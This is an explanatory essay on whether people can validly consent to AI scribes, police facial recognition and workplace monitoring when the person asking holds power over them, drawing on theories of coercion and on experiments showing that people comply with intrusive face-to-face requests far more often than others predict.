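# Consent to AI Use When the Person Asking Holds Power

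## What people are asked to agree to, and who asks them

Consent is how people ordinarily let others do things to them that would otherwise be wrong, such as operating on them, searching their bags or recording what they say. Organisations now ask for consent to use artificial intelligence too, often on the spot. A doctor asks a patient whether she may switch on software that records the visit and drafts the notes. A police officer asks to scan the face of someone on the street, or asks them to hand over their unlocked phone. An employer asks staff to accept software that tracks their work. In each case the person asking holds power over the person answering, and philosophers, psychologists, judges and regulators have all had to consider how much such consent is worth.

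### The scribe in the consulting room

An ambient AI scribe is software that records a medical visit in the background and drafts the clinical note from the audio, so the doctor doesn't have to dictate. Mara Gordon, a family physician in Camden, New Jersey, describes using one in NPR's *I'm a human doctor with human intelligence* (2026). She asks whether the patient is comfortable with the tool. If the patient says yes, she starts an app on her own smartphone and sets the phone on the desk. The software separates the speakers' voices and transcribes the conversation. After the visit, a large language model (the kind of AI behind ChatGPT) rewrites the transcript as a note in the standard medical format, which the doctor should then check. The app uploads the audio to a cloud service built to comply with HIPAA, the US health privacy law, and most vendors delete the recording after a set period.

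A patient whose doctor uses an AI scribe can see the phone on the desk but little else of how the system works. The ethicists Ursin and Salloch (2026), in *The Ethics of AI Scribes as Epistemic Agents*, compare the software with the human scribes some doctors employ to take notes. A human scribe works under the physician's supervision, whereas a vendor processes the conversation when software is used. They count the patient's agreement to commercial reuse of the data among the newer concerns. The legal scholars Gerke and Simon (2025), in *How Should We Think About Ambient Listening and Transcription Technologies’ Influences*, point out that HIPAA no longer applies once a hospital has removed names, voices and other identifiers from the data, even though other datasets can make it fairly easy to work out whose data it was. AI scribes also make mistakes. Gordon has caught them getting a patient's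 age or gender wrong, and they are known for confusing "I do" with "I do not", which could reverse a patient's answer about chest pain.

These tools are already common, though counts of their use are imprecise. According to *Ambient AI Tool Adoption in US Hospitals and Associated Factors* (2026), 62.6% of the 2,784 US hospitals that use Epic, the country's largest medical records system, had adopted one by June 2025. That figure includes every hospital in a health system that was still installing the software, so it overstates how often patients encounter it. Surveys by the company Doximity found that 29% of US physicians used voice-based documentation tools such as scribes in January 2026, up from 20% the previous April.

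British estimates of AI scribe use are further apart. *Use of AI scribes in UK primary care* (Derksen, Yekezare and colleagues, 2026) found that 40% of 598 general practitioners (GPs, or family doctors) were current users. A separate survey of 1,003 GPs, *Ambient AI in primary care*, put the figure at 14% in August 2025. Growth may explain part of the gap, but differences between the samples probably explain more. Derksen and colleagues' respondents were younger and more often male than English GPs as a whole, and men in that survey used scribes more. The findings on how GPs came to use the tools seem solid. Of the current users, 63% had chosen their scribe on a colleague's recommendation, and only 26% had one that their practice had commissioned. The GPs named 34 different products, so a patient who agrees to "an AI notetaker" could be agreeing to any one of them, and the doctor may be the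 only person at the practice who has looked at its terms.

### The officer with a phone

London's Metropolitan Police are testing what they call operator-initiated facial recognition. An officer photographs someone's face with a phone app, which compares the picture with police databases in real time. According to Computer Weekly, the city's mayor, Sadiq Khan, reasoned that this lets officers check the identity of a person they have stopped without arresting them and taking them to a police station. The police have promised to delete the biometric data immediately if there is no match, according to Hackney Citizen's *Met Police trialling use of handheld facial recognition technology, mayor confirms*.

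US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) agents photograph people with an app named Mobile Fortify, which compares each picture with more than 200 million images, according to Common Dreams. The app then gives the agent the person's name, nationality and any deportation orders (Reason, 2025). Biometric Update, reporting on government plans to give the technology to local police, wrote that the system records where the officer took each picture and keeps the picture for 15 years, whether or not it finds a match. This applies to US citizens too. Just Futures Law (2026), a legal advocacy group, counted more than 100,000 uses of the app.

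So an innocent person's face might be deleted within moments or kept until the 2040s, and the person can't tell which from seeing an officer hold up a phone. Looking it up beforehand might not have helped. When Khan first confirmed the London trial in February 2026, the police force's website still carried a statement that it did not use this technology, according to the London Assembly's *Mayor forced to reveal handheld live facial recognition trial* (2026). Wilding and Dathan (2026) reported in *Police expand use of facial recognition apps* that other British forces have been quietly adopting similar apps.

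Sometimes the officer asks for the phone itself. That request is older and need not involve AI, but it exposes much more than a picture of a face. An unlocked phone holds messages, photographs, contacts and often a history of where its owner has been, and once the owner hands it over, they can't see what the officer opens or copies.

### The employer's software

Monitoring at work collects more kinds of data than either of the others, and it is continuous. Eurofound's *Employee monitoring* (2024), an overview from the EU agency for living and working conditions, describes keyloggers that record every keystroke, webcams, wearable sensors, and computer vision (software that interprets camera images). Some employers also use algorithms to guess from workers' public social media posts who is about to leave or who might embarrass the company. The employer receives all this data, usually through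 systems whose workings employees can't inspect.

The monitoring a worker agreed to can also change later. During the COVID-19 pandemic, employers used computer vision to check that staff wore protective equipment and kept their distance. With biometric features added, the same cameras can detect behaviour and personal characteristics. A worker who agreed to a safety measure in 2020 may find that their consent now covers much more.

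Eurofound describes monitoring as common practice and reports that demand for monitoring software jumped during the pandemic and has not dropped since, but it gives no percentages. Reliable figures would be hard to get from workers, because some of the software collects data without their knowledge. Only a few EU countries explicitly outlaw this.

### What a yes has to contain

Valid consent is agreement that gives real permission, and ethicists usually break it into parts. The person must first be competent to decide. Ursin and Salloch note that patients in an emergency may be too distressed or disoriented to consent meaningfully. The asker then owes *disclosure*, an honest account of what the system collects, who receives it and what happens to someone who declines. *Understanding* means that the person has taken this in, which a correct leaflet doesn't guarantee. *Voluntariness* is freedom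 from controlling pressure. *Authorisation* is giving permission for this particular use, rather than merely going along with it.

The law often requires less. Gerke and Simon explain that in US medicine, informed consent doctrine typically requires a doctor to disclose the risks a reasonable patient would weigh in deciding on a treatment. An AI scribe isn't a treatment and plays no part in choosing one, so in their view the doctrine probably doesn't require the doctor to mention it. Laws against secret recording may separately require permission, and lawsuits over scribes have begun to test those laws. Gerke and Simon think the doctor's ethical duty to disclose is likely broader than the legal one.

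Assent is the outward act of saying or signalling yes, such as a nod, a signature or a ticked box. Other people can observe only this act, and the deployer (the organisation that uses the system, such as a hospital or a police force) keeps a record of it. A person who assents may or may not have given valid consent.

Gerke and Simon use an invented case to show how much a consent form can differ from the conversation in the clinic. A patient, XY, gets the forms before a first visit with a new doctor and declines the AI scribe. XY wants to ask whether cannabis and psychedelic mushrooms might be causing some new symptoms, and doesn't want that recorded. According to the form, refusing won't affect care. At the clinic, a medical assistant mentions that most patients consent and can't explain how the visit will go without the tool. The doctor tells XY that she relies on it for her notes now,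 and asks, "Is there something specific you're concerned about?" XY feels awkward and gives in. At the end of the visit, the doctor asks about any other concerns, and XY says there are none.

Here the clinic gets consent from a patient who had decided to refuse while at home, with time to think. The patient then leaves without asking the question that prompted that decision.

### Why these requests are hard to refuse

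There is a power asymmetry between doctor and patient, police officer and pedestrian, and employer and employee, because one side can affect the other's health, liberty or income far more than the reverse. This power can shape the answer to a request for consent even when nobody abuses it. XY's doctor makes no threats and might have responded decently to a refusal.

Much of the difficulty comes from people's dependence on whoever is asking. A patient needs the doctor's help during the appointment and may have nowhere else to go. Gerke and Simon mention patients whose insurance covers few doctors, or who lack transport to reach another one. Someone stopped by the police wants to leave and, if Khan is right about the alternative to a scan, may expect to be taken to the station for objecting. An employee depends on the employer for next month's pay.

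Time is also short, at least for the first two. They are asked as the consultation starts or at the kerb, when nobody is going to read a vendor's data policy. Employees may get a document and a week to read it, which is better, but their dependence lasts for years, while a patient's may last an afternoon.

The request also comes from a person who is waiting for an answer. Saying no risks seeming rude or distrustful, or as if one has something to hide. XY might fear that the doctor will label them "difficult" before the examination begins. This is social pressure, which comes from politeness and deference rather than threats, and theories of coercion differ on whether it can invalidate consent. The wording adds to the pressure, because the assistant and the doctor both speak as though recording were normal and XY had to justify an exception. The arrangement was formally opt-in, requiring a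 yes before any recording, but in practice it had become opt-out, with recording going ahead unless the patient objected.

Consent can still be meaningful when the person asking holds power. Plenty of patients presumably like a doctor who looks at them instead of a keyboard, which is the benefit Gordon values most, and Gerke and Simon allow that even XY might end up trusting the doctor more. But a patient's yes doesn't show whether they agreed willingly or felt unable to refuse.

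### Three faults, three remedies

When a yes falls short of valid consent, the remedy depends on the reason. Some people did not know about the recording or the 15 years of storage because nobody told them. The remedy is to tell them, which is easy.

Others were told but *did not understand*. The reader whose letter Gordon answers in the NPR column may be one of them. The reader agreed to a scribe, later felt "a little freaked out", and wrote to ask whether there was any reason to worry, so they probably had not understood where the recording would go. Gerke and Simon suggest a short video about the tool and its risks, with staff available to answer questions. That costs more than a notice on the wall, and it needs to happen before the patient is on the examination table.

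Other people knew about the AI and understood it but *did not feel able to refuse*. This was the only problem in XY's case, so a better video would not have helped. The problem was the refusal path, meaning who does the extra work when a person says no and what service that person then gets. The clinic had promised an ordinary visit without the scribe but had made no arrangements to provide one. Fixing that means changing how the clinic runs, so it is the remedy organisations will be most tempted to replace with another leaflet.

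The faults can also occur together. The letter-writer may have felt awkward about refusing and also been unsure what the software did, and the yes alone doesn't show which faults were present. Fixing one fault doesn't fix the others. A patient who is free to refuse but doesn't know that a company will process the recording has been given no reason to refuse.

### When nobody asks

In a large share of real encounters, nobody asks for consent. London's police also run live facial recognition, in which fixed cameras on lampposts and similar structures compare every passing face with a watchlist. More than 470,000 people walked past the cameras during a six-month pilot in the south London borough of Croydon, and the police made 173 arrests, according to SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026). That is about one arrest for every 2,700 passers-by, none of whom had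 to agree to be scanned.

In GP surgeries too, some users of AI scribes don't routinely ask for patients' consent. Of the 141 scribe users in *Ambient AI in primary care*, 63% said they routinely did.

The GPs can fix the problem by starting to ask for consent. The police don't claim to need it, so any justification for what they do has to come from somewhere else, such as a statute. Critics say the existing law is not enough. The civil liberties group Big Brother Watch wants the London force to stop using live facial recognition until Parliament has legislated. Under European data protection law, too, an organisation needs a legal basis for using personal data, and consent is only one of several.

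With handheld scans, a person may be asked for permission without being able to refuse. In November 2026 Big Brother Watch objected that the London trial, by then used by 100 officers, allows scans without consent, and the US Department of Homeland Security acknowledged in an internal document that ICE gives people no opportunity to decline. An agent may still ask "mind if I take your picture?", out of courtesy or to keep things calm, and the person may nod. The nod authorises nothing, because the agent can take the picture either way, but it would look like consent to a bystander or on body-worn video.

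## What makes an agreement voluntary

When an agent can take someone's picture with or without their agreement, a nod is easy to judge because refusing would have changed nothing. Agreement is harder to judge when the person could have refused but was under pressure not to. Philosophers have studied this mostly through examples about robbers, surgeons and employers, and they disagree about which kinds of pressure invalidate an agreement. Applying each theory to the same example makes the disagreements easier to see.

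A patient agrees to an AI scribe. She is competent, and she knows what the software records and who receives it, so only the voluntariness of her yes is in doubt. There are four versions of her situation:

- *No Scribe, No Care*: the doctor says she only sees patients who accept the recording.
- *Seeming Difficult*: the doctor asks pleasantly and mentions no consequences, but the patient fears that refusing will mark her as difficult.
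- *Short Visit*: the doctor explains that without the scribe there will be less time to talk.
- *Front Desk*: a receptionist asked by text message days earlier. The software is either on or off when the visit starts, and since it is sometimes off for other reasons, the doctor never learns what the patient answered.

### Threats and baselines

The modern debate starts with Robert Nozick's 1969 essay "Coercion". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion*, Nozick thought that one person coerces another out of doing something if he means to stop her, he tells her he will attach a bad consequence to it, and she believes him and holds back partly for that reason. In the scribe example, the patient holds back from refusing. *Seeming Difficult* isn't coercion on this analysis, because the doctor hasn't told her of any consequence.

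But a shopkeeper also attaches a consequence to not paying, since you leave without the goods. To tell threats from offers, Nozick compared a proposal with a *baseline*, the normal or expected course of events without it. If refusing the proposal leaves you worse off than the baseline, it was a threat. "Normal or expected" could mean what usually happens or what ought to happen. In Nozick's example, a slave owner who beats a slave every morning says he will skip tomorrow's beating if the slave does some task. That is an offer compared with what usually happens but a threat compared with what ought to happen, and "threat" is surely the right description. Nozick proposed that when the two baselines differ, we should use the one the person receiving the proposal prefers.

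Whether the doctor's proposal in *Short Visit* is an offer or a threat depends on the baseline. Suppose appointments have always lasted fifteen minutes, including the typing. If the clinic keeps fifteen-minute slots, a patient who refuses the scribe gets the visit she always got, so the doctor is offering her something better. If the clinic has cut its slots to ten minutes because the software does the typing, refusing leaves her with less than before, so the proposal is a threat. After a few years, though, everyone will expect ten-minute slots, and the same proposal will count as an offer when measured against what usually happens. That baseline therefore protects patients less as the tools spread.

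Alan Wertheimer, whose 1987 book *Coercion* became the standard treatment, used the moral baseline. He held that a proposal coerces someone if it would leave her worse off than she ought to be, usually by violating her rights, and if she has no reasonable choice but to give in. The second condition excludes threats that are wrongful but trivial. Millum and Garnett, in *How Payment for Research Participation Can Be Coercive* (2019), illustrate the first condition with a surgeon who tells a man with appendicitis that he is likely to die unless he agrees to an operation. He may be in as much danger as a robber's victim, but the surgeon doesn't coerce him because she isn't proposing to violate his rights.

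Two cases in Garnett (2018), in *Coercion*, show that whether a demand is coercive can depend on what the person already has a right to. A private pharmacist charges a fair $50 for a medicine that the customer urgently needs. A publicly funded pharmacist, who is supposed to dispense the same medicine for free, demands a $50 kickback. Both customers have little choice but to pay, but only the second pharmacist is coercive, because only the second customer already had a right to the medicine. By the same reasoning, *No Scribe, No Care* is coercion if the doctor works in a public service and owes the patient an appointment, at least if the patient can't easily see someone else. A private doctor with no duty to take her on doesn't coerce her by setting the same condition.

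Some theorists who use a moral baseline might still object to the private doctor's proposal. Kiener's encyclopedia entry *Coercion* describes a group who also object to proposals that tie a permissible act to an unrelated demand, as when a blackmailer threatens to report a real crime unless the criminal joins a clinical trial. Whether the private doctor does something similar depends on whether the recording is part of the patient's care or a separate favour to the clinic, and doctors and patients may well disagree about that.

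The moral baseline has a weakness when the technology is new. We can't use it to find out whether patients have a right to an unrecorded appointment, because we need to know that before we can apply the test. Sometimes a clinic settles the question by making a promise. In Gerke and Simon's example, XY's clinic promised in writing that refusing wouldn't affect care. That promise gave XY a claim to an ordinary visit, whether or not patients in general have one.

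### Having no acceptable alternative

Serena Olsaretti thinks it is a mistake to make voluntariness depend on rights. She criticised Nozick's account of voluntary choice in *Freedom, Force and Choice* (1998). On the account she went on to develop, a person acts non-voluntarily if she does something *because* she has no acceptable alternative. The standard for "acceptable" is objective, so someone who thinks champagne is the only acceptable drink still chooses it voluntarily. It doesn't matter who removed the alternatives, or whether anyone did.

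In *The Concept of Voluntariness*, Colburn (2008) retells two of Olsaretti's examples. Daisy is free to leave her city, but it is surrounded by desert and she would die on the way. She stays for that reason, so she stays non-voluntarily. Wendy's city has a fence she couldn't get through, so she isn't free to leave, but she stays voluntarily because she likes living there. A pedestrian who doesn't mind a compulsory face scan also undergoes it voluntarily in this sense, so this kind of voluntariness isn't enough for permission.

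On this account, whether the patient in *No Scribe, No Care* agrees voluntarily depends on how bad it would be for her to go without the appointment, not on whether the doctor is public or private. If she has found a lump and there's no other doctor for fifty miles, she says yes because the alternative is unacceptable. If she needs a form signed, that probably isn't why she says yes. The same test applies to *Short Visit*, where losing five minutes might be serious for one patient and a relief for another. In *Seeming Difficult* the patient would usually be acting voluntarily. Colburn argues that an alternative is unacceptable only if it would be unreasonable to expect someone to bear it, and a doctor's passing irritation isn't that bad.

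A false belief can make an agreement non-voluntary. Colburn imagines a bank manager, Hilda, who opens the safe for a robber because she thinks he will shoot her, not knowing that his gun is empty. She acts non-voluntarily. Similarly, a patient who believes that her doctor will stop taking her symptoms seriously if she refuses may be agreeing non-voluntarily, even if this doctor would never do that. One truthful sentence about what happens if she says no could make her choice voluntary. Psychologists can measure how free she felt, but that would not show whether her fear was accurate.

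Another patient might agree because she thinks it would be wrong to make a tired doctor spend the evening typing. Colburn would call her choice voluntary. He thinks only serious harm to oneself, or to people whose welfare one takes as one's own, can make a choice non-voluntary, since otherwise anyone who jumps into a pond to save a drowning baby would be acting non-voluntarily. In her reply, *The Concept of Voluntariness*, Olsaretti accepts his point about beliefs but argues that the moral character of the options should count too.

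Olsaretti was asking when we can hold people responsible for the costs of their choices, for example when workers take dangerous jobs. Whether a surgeon may operate is a different question, and her account has an awkward result if we use it as a test of valid consent. The man with appendicitis agrees to surgery because he'll probably die otherwise, so his consent would be non-voluntary and presumably void. Responsibility for costs does matter for AI scribes, but later on, such as when a vendor leaks the recording. In *No Scribe, No Care*, the clinic often couldn't tell the patient that she accepted that risk, even if her consent was good enough to permit the recording.

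### Serving someone else's purposes

Garnett thinks that people who argue about coercion often use the word for two things. The first is a wrong that can make an agreement void, and he accepts an account of it close to Wertheimer's rights-based one. The second is being forced to serve someone else's purposes, which is a way for a person's life to go badly. He and Millum call the first *consent-undermining coercion* and the second *coercion as subjection*.

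Their standard example of subjection is someone who offers a starving person food in return for dangerous and degrading work. If the starving person had no right to help, the offer doesn't violate any rights. But he still has no choice except to do what the other person wants. Millum and Garnett set three conditions for subjection:

1. The person does something because it is her only way to avoid an outcome that she considers unacceptably bad.
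2. Someone else got her to do it by helping to bring that situation about.
3. That other person has motives for this that she doesn't share.

The second condition excludes natural misfortunes. A storm can force you to cancel a boat trip, but it doesn't subject you to anyone's will.

The doctor in *No Scribe, No Care* subjects the patient to her will if the patient can't bear to go without the appointment. The degree of subjection depends partly on the third condition. If the doctor mainly wants to look at the patient instead of a keyboard, and the patient wants that too, there is little subjection. There is more if the purpose is to fit in extra appointments or to supply a vendor with data. In *Seeming Difficult* the doctor hasn't arranged for the patient to be afraid, so there is no subjection. There might be some if a clinic told its staff to say "most patients consent" because it knew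 the phrase made people embarrassed to refuse.

Subjection alone doesn't make consent invalid. Millum and Garnett point out that a patient may be subject to a surgeon's will and still give valid consent to an appendectomy. They treat subjection as a harm, and think that in medical research it should be weighed with a study's other risks and benefits. The same reasoning could apply to a hospital that made care conditional on recording. Even if every patient's consent were valid, the hospital would do them some harm and would need a large enough benefit to justify it.

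Scott Anderson's theory of coercion doesn't use baselines. As Kiener summarises it, one person coerces another by using a significant difference in power to constrain what the other can do. *Of Theories of Coercion, Two Axes, and The Importance of the Coercer* criticises baseline theories for concentrating on the person who gives in and neglecting what the coercer does. Anderson's approach suits the police well, since what they can do to people who resist gives force to an officer's polite request. But it's less helpful about consent. Kiener notes that people who define coercion without moral terms often admit that they can't directly explain when coercion makes consent invalid.

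### Pressure the asker did not create

Dougherty (2019), in *Why does duress undermine consent?*, gives reasons to think the baseline theories may apply to *Seeming Difficult* even though the doctor makes no threat. In one of his examples, someone lets a man named Menace pinch them because a reliable witness says that Menace smashes the glasses of anyone who refuses. The consent is invalid even though Menace hasn't said anything and may not intend to frighten anyone.

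Dougherty explains this with his Complaint Principle. Roughly, consent is invalid if a person gives it only because someone is attaching a penalty to refusing, and they have a legitimate complaint about how the penalty changes their incentives. Another pair of examples shows why the complaint must be legitimate. In one, a customer tells a struggling club owner that he'll take his business elsewhere, costing the club $1,000, unless he is let into the VIP area. In the other, he threatens to spread false rumours that would cost the club the same amount. The owner is under the same financial pressure in both cases, but has a legitimate complaint only about the rumours, so the consent is invalid only in that case.

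In *Seeming Difficult*, Dougherty's principle makes the validity of the patient's consent depend on how the doctor really treats people who refuse, which the patient can't see. If the doctor is short with them, or writes "uncooperative" in their records, the patient's consent is invalid even though nobody threatened her. If the doctor would have accepted a refusal and taken notes by hand, the patient has no obvious complaint against the doctor. Dougherty mostly sets mistaken beliefs aside, so his principle offers little guidance on a patient whose fear is groundless.

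Dougherty also thinks a penalty need not be severe to invalidate consent. Millum (2013) disagrees in *Consent Under Pressure*. If a robber says "Your money or I mock you!", Millum expects the victim to resist and doesn't think so weak a threat makes the handover invalid. So if the patient in *Short Visit* agrees only to save three minutes, Millum would probably count her consent as valid, while Dougherty would not if she is entitled to those minutes. I expect most people would intuitively agree with Millum about the mockery, but Dougherty has a decent argument. We ask people to withstand some pressure before we excuse them for doing wrong, and someone who gives up her own rights under pressure hasn't done wrong.

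Often the person asking for consent didn't make the rule that penalizes refusal. Suppose the hospital's managers halve appointment times for patients who refuse the scribe, and the doctor thinks this is unfair but can't change it. The patient asks her to switch the scribe on so that he can keep the full appointment. Dougherty allows an exception for cases like this. If a bully will smash your vase unless a bystander smashes your teapot, and you ask the bystander to smash the teapot, he has your valid consent because he is doing what you want in circumstances he can't control. Gerver (2021), in *Consent and Third-Party Coercion*, reaches a similar result by asking whether the person receiving consent has offered every option that he himself owes. Millum would say that the consent is invalid if the managers' pressure is illegitimate and strong enough, but that the doctor may go ahead if doing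 so is a reasonable joint decision for her and the patient.

All of them would probably let the doctor record, but the managers can't use this defence because they imposed the penalty. That matters because the patient says yes only once, and the clinic will treat it as permission for the doctor, the hospital and the vendor. It also limits what *Front Desk* achieves, since keeping the answer from the doctor removes the patient's reason to worry about the doctor but not any reason she has to worry about the hospital.

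Sometimes no particular person is responsible for the pressure to agree. *Contemporary human rights violations in female sterilization care* uses the term "constrained market consent" for cases where a patient is fully informed and has been offered no incentive, but has no other way to limit her fertility. A patient whose insurance covers only one clinic, which uses an AI scribe for everyone, is in a milder version of this position. Pressure can also shape what people want before they are asked to agree. *Consent and the Formation of Preferences* (2026), on the Blog of the APA (the American Philosophical Association), considers people whose preferences are genuine but came about in troubling ways. Outside influence alone can't spoil their consent, because nearly all preferences come from it. The natural suggestion is that the pressure has to be strong, social and unjust to spoil consent.

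A patient who learned as a child that doctors punish people who argue might meet all three conditions. Her doctor didn't cause that fear and couldn't be expected to detect it. Dougherty doesn't settle whether this kind of pressure matters, but suggests asking which parts of the social environment a person has to accept when she consents and which she can still complain about. I think that is the right question, though it will be very hard to answer for most actual patients.

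### Justifying the request to the person

In his book *Voluntary Consent* (2023), Kiener argues that consent is voluntary if and only if the process of obtaining it fits certain principles of interpersonal justification. His earlier paper, *When do nudges undermine voluntary consent?* (2021), applies the idea to nudges, which steer a choice without forbidding anything. People usually judge nudges by whether they are transparent, easy to resist and compatible with rational choice. Kiener thinks those conditions need so much modification to work for medical consent that it is simpler to ask whether the nudge can be justified to the patient.

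This theory catches problems that the others miss. When the medical assistant told XY that most patients consent, nobody threatened anything. The test is whether she could have justified the remark if XY had asked why she made it. She might have been able to if she wanted to give XY an idea of how common consent is, but not if she said it because it gets people to give in.

The table applies these theories to the four versions of the example. The applications are my own where the philosophers had other cases in mind.

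## Experiments on refusing a request made face to face

The patient in *Seeming Difficult* says yes because she doesn't want to annoy her doctor. Philosophers disagree about whether such pressure can spoil her consent, but we can't tell from their arguments how strong the pressure is, since she might be unusually timid or most people might do the same. Psychologists have studied this pressure by making intrusive requests of real people, counting the refusals, and comparing the number with other people's predictions.

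### Handing over an unlocked phone

Sommers and Bohns designed the experiments in *The Voluntariness of Voluntary Consent* (2019) with police searches in mind. American police can search someone without a warrant if the person voluntarily agrees, and a judge may later have to decide how free that person was to refuse. Sommers and Bohns suspected that people who only imagine such a request overestimate how easy it is to refuse.

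The researchers asked for phones because they expected most people to find that intrusive. The first experiment involved 203 undergraduates at a university in the north-eastern United States. Nearly all kept private messages, emails and photographs on their phones, 78% used their phones for banking, and half stored passwords or other sensitive information on them.

The researchers randomly assigned about half the students to receive the request in person. Before the study began, an experimenter asked each of them to unlock their phone and hand it over, saying they needed to take it out of the room for a moment "to check for some things". The experimenters were three undergraduates in ordinary clothes. If a student agreed, the experimenter took the phone out, waited five seconds and brought it back. If a student refused, the experimenter went straight to a questionnaire. The other students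 sat in the same laboratory and had met the same experimenter, but they only read about the request. They said whether they would hand over their phone and whether a reasonable person would.

Of the 103 students who got the request, 100 (97.1%) handed over their phones. Among those who only imagined it, 27.6% said they would comply and 14.1% said a reasonable person would. Psychologists use the term "underestimation of compliance" for this pattern, in which people who imagine a request expect far more refusals than occur when someone makes it.

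Only two students voiced any unease or objection. According to the experimenters' notes, 56 gave up their phones without hesitating. Another 28 asked a question first, but often a practical one, such as whether to take the passcode off. Fewer than ten asked what the search was for, and they were told that the experimenter had a list of illegal apps to look for but couldn't say which ones.

All the students also rated how free they felt, or would feel, to refuse. The researchers combined five ratings, including how awkward and how easy refusing would be, into a scale from 1 to 7. Students who had received the request averaged 3.3, and students who imagined it averaged 4.1. That gap is modest compared with the gap in behaviour. The students who imagined the request expected to feel only moderately free, so they foresaw much of the awkwardness but apparently were wrong to think they would refuse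 anyway.

### Telling people they can refuse

Sommers and Bohns ran a second experiment with 200 students to test whether students complied because they thought they had to. The procedure was the same, except that half the students also heard that they had the right to refuse and that refusing wouldn't affect their participation or payment. Among students who were actually asked for their phones, 90.4% handed them over without this notice and 83.0% did so with it. With groups of this size, chance alone could easily produce such a difference.

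The students had taken the notice in. The researchers asked them afterwards whether they could have refused and still taken part for full payment. Only 30% of those who had heard no notice were sure that they could, and 60% didn't know. Of those who had heard it, 81% were sure. (These figures include students who only imagined the request, but the two groups answered alike.)

Most of the students who heard the notice therefore knew they could keep their phones without consequences, but handed them over anyway. If they were reluctant, a fuller explanation wouldn't have helped them any more than it would have helped XY. Drivers in Ohio who got a comparable notice from the police often didn't believe it. That problem might be easier to solve, since the police could try to make the notice more convincing.

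The experiment was too small to show that the notice had no effect. Five of the 52 students who heard no notice refused, compared with nine of the 53 who heard it. By a rough calculation from those numbers, the notice could have changed compliance by anything from a 5-point rise to a 20-point fall. The students who heard the notice also reported feeling a little freer, but that difference could be due to chance. The safer conclusion is that a large majority complies even after hearing and believing a clear notice. It is unclear whether the notice helps a minority refuse.

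Among students who only imagined the request, the notice raised the share who said they would comply from 12.2% to 30.4%, a change that just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. Sommers and Bohns hadn't expected this and suggest that the friendly wording made the request look more acceptable. If they are right, a notice like this in a consent script could reassure a hospital's ethics committee much more than it helps patients.

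### Bags, browsing histories and paid guesses

The 2019 students may have guessed that nothing terrible could happen to a phone taken out of the room briefly and checked for unnamed "things". *Consent searches and underestimation of compliance* (Sommers and Bohns, 2024) tested a request that gave people more reason to worry. Experimenters asked people to unlock their phones so that the experimenter could read their browser search history, where many people feel they have something to hide. In that experiment, 92% complied, while 27% of people imagining the request said they would.

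Another of the 2024 experiments replaced the phone with a purse, backpack or other bag. People again complied much more often than others predicted, so the first result is less likely to be specific to phones. A third experiment used a more representative sample than the usual students and offered money for accurate predictions. The gap persisted, so it can't be explained by forecasters not trying.

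The Cornell University press release *Citizens found to often act against self-interest in granting police consent* (Greco, 2024) reports figures from one of these experiments. About 95% of the people who got the request complied. People who had only imagined it guessed, on average, that 44% would. Those who had just received it guessed 67%, even though most of them had complied a few minutes earlier. Bohns says in the release that when she and Sommers first tried the phone request, no one refused for two weeks.

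Online participants also guessed far too low when estimating how many Los Angeles drivers agree to a police search, so the error isn't confined to the laboratory. It depends on being at a distance from the request. A manager who sits at a desk drafting the consent wording for an AI scribe is in the same position as the students who imagined the experimenter's request, and so is a judge who asks what a "reasonable person" would have felt free to do. Someone who answers a survey with "I'd just say no" is making the same kind of forecast.

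People who ask for consent also overestimate how well informed the people giving it feel. OBHDP (2025), a newsletter from the journal *Organizational Behavior and Human Decision Processes*, summarises four studies by Rachel Schlund and Bohns that consistently found this. The newsletter gives the example of Verizon New England, which in the early 2000s required employees to carry company phones with GPS tracking. The employees formally consented, but later questioned whether they had understood how far the surveillance went. The studies concern information more than pressure, and the example involves location tracking rather than AI, but an employer that installs monitoring software may be just as ready to think that its staff knew what they were agreeing to.

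### Authority, embarrassment or habit

Legal scholars who doubt that people agree freely to searches have often cited Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, in which most participants followed an experimenter's orders to give what they took to be dangerous electric shocks to a protesting victim. The comparison is weaker than it looks because Milgram's experimenter pressed people to continue when they tried to stop. Hardly anyone would call it consent if a police officer told someone that they had no choice, or if a doctor refused to take no for an answer. Consent is harder to judge when the person asks politely, asks only once, and would accept a refusal.

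The two situations also differ in whose interests are at stake. Milgram's participants believed they were harming someone else, so they had a duty to stop. A person who agrees to a search or a recording gives up something of their own, which they are entitled to do. High obedience in Milgram's laboratory therefore shows that many people failed in their duty, whereas many of the people who comply in a consent experiment might be happy to agree.

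Sommers and Bohns's experimenters were no older than 22 and had much less authority than Milgram's, a 31-year-old man in a laboratory coat. Some students may still have deferred to whoever was running the study, but the researchers think embarrassment is at least as likely to explain why students complied. Refusing a direct request implies that the person asking can't be trusted or shouldn't have asked, and most people will put up with a lot to avoid implying that to someone's face.

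Bohns's earlier work supports this explanation. Across several studies, she and her colleagues had participants approach more than 14,000 strangers and ask them to do things such as lend a phone, tell a lie or vandalise a library book. The participants had little authority and weren't in a laboratory, yet the strangers found it harder to refuse than the participants had expected. Fewer people complied when the request came by email or on a flyer. Milgram also got less obedience when the experimenter gave instructions by telephone.

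Another possibility is that the students weren't thinking. In an experiment by Ellen Langer and colleagues, people waiting for a photocopier let a stranger go first just as readily when he said he had "to make copies" as when he said he was in a rush. Needing to make copies doesn't explain why he should go first, but the request had the familiar form of a favour followed by an explanation. Checking a phone "for some things" is a similarly empty reason. In the 2024 experiments, according to Greco, people who received the request reported more mindlessness than was predicted by people who only imagined it.

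Someone who agrees out of embarrassment has made a decision under social pressure, but someone who agrees by habit has hardly made one, so their yes does not fully authorise what was asked. A pause before answering might help people who agree by habit but only prolong the discomfort of those who are embarrassed. The experiments can't distinguish the two groups, and both probably took part.

If people agree mainly because refusing is embarrassing, the way a request arrives should matter a great deal. Sommers and Bohns expected more refusals if people could tick "no" on a form in private, but little difference if the person asking stood over them while they filled it in. By that reasoning, a consent screen on a tablet is easier to refuse than a doctor, unless a receptionist hands over the tablet and waits. It also suggests that people would find it easier to refuse software than a person, because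 a refusal can't embarrass software. This last point is a prediction, since all these results come from requests made by people.

### Whether the students minded

A compliance rate doesn't show how many people wanted to comply. The students may have handed over their phones because they felt unable to refuse, or because they didn't much care. In the second case, the people who only imagined the request overestimated how much they would mind.

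Sommers and Bohns favour the first reading. In their second experiment, 17 students who handed over their phones said a reasonable person wouldn't have done so, while only five who refused thought a reasonable person would have agreed. The researchers infer that many students felt they had been pressured into doing something unreasonable. They add that people go to real trouble to protect their phones. In a 2016 survey, 71% of American smartphone owners locked their screens, and the average user unlocks the phone about 110 times a day.

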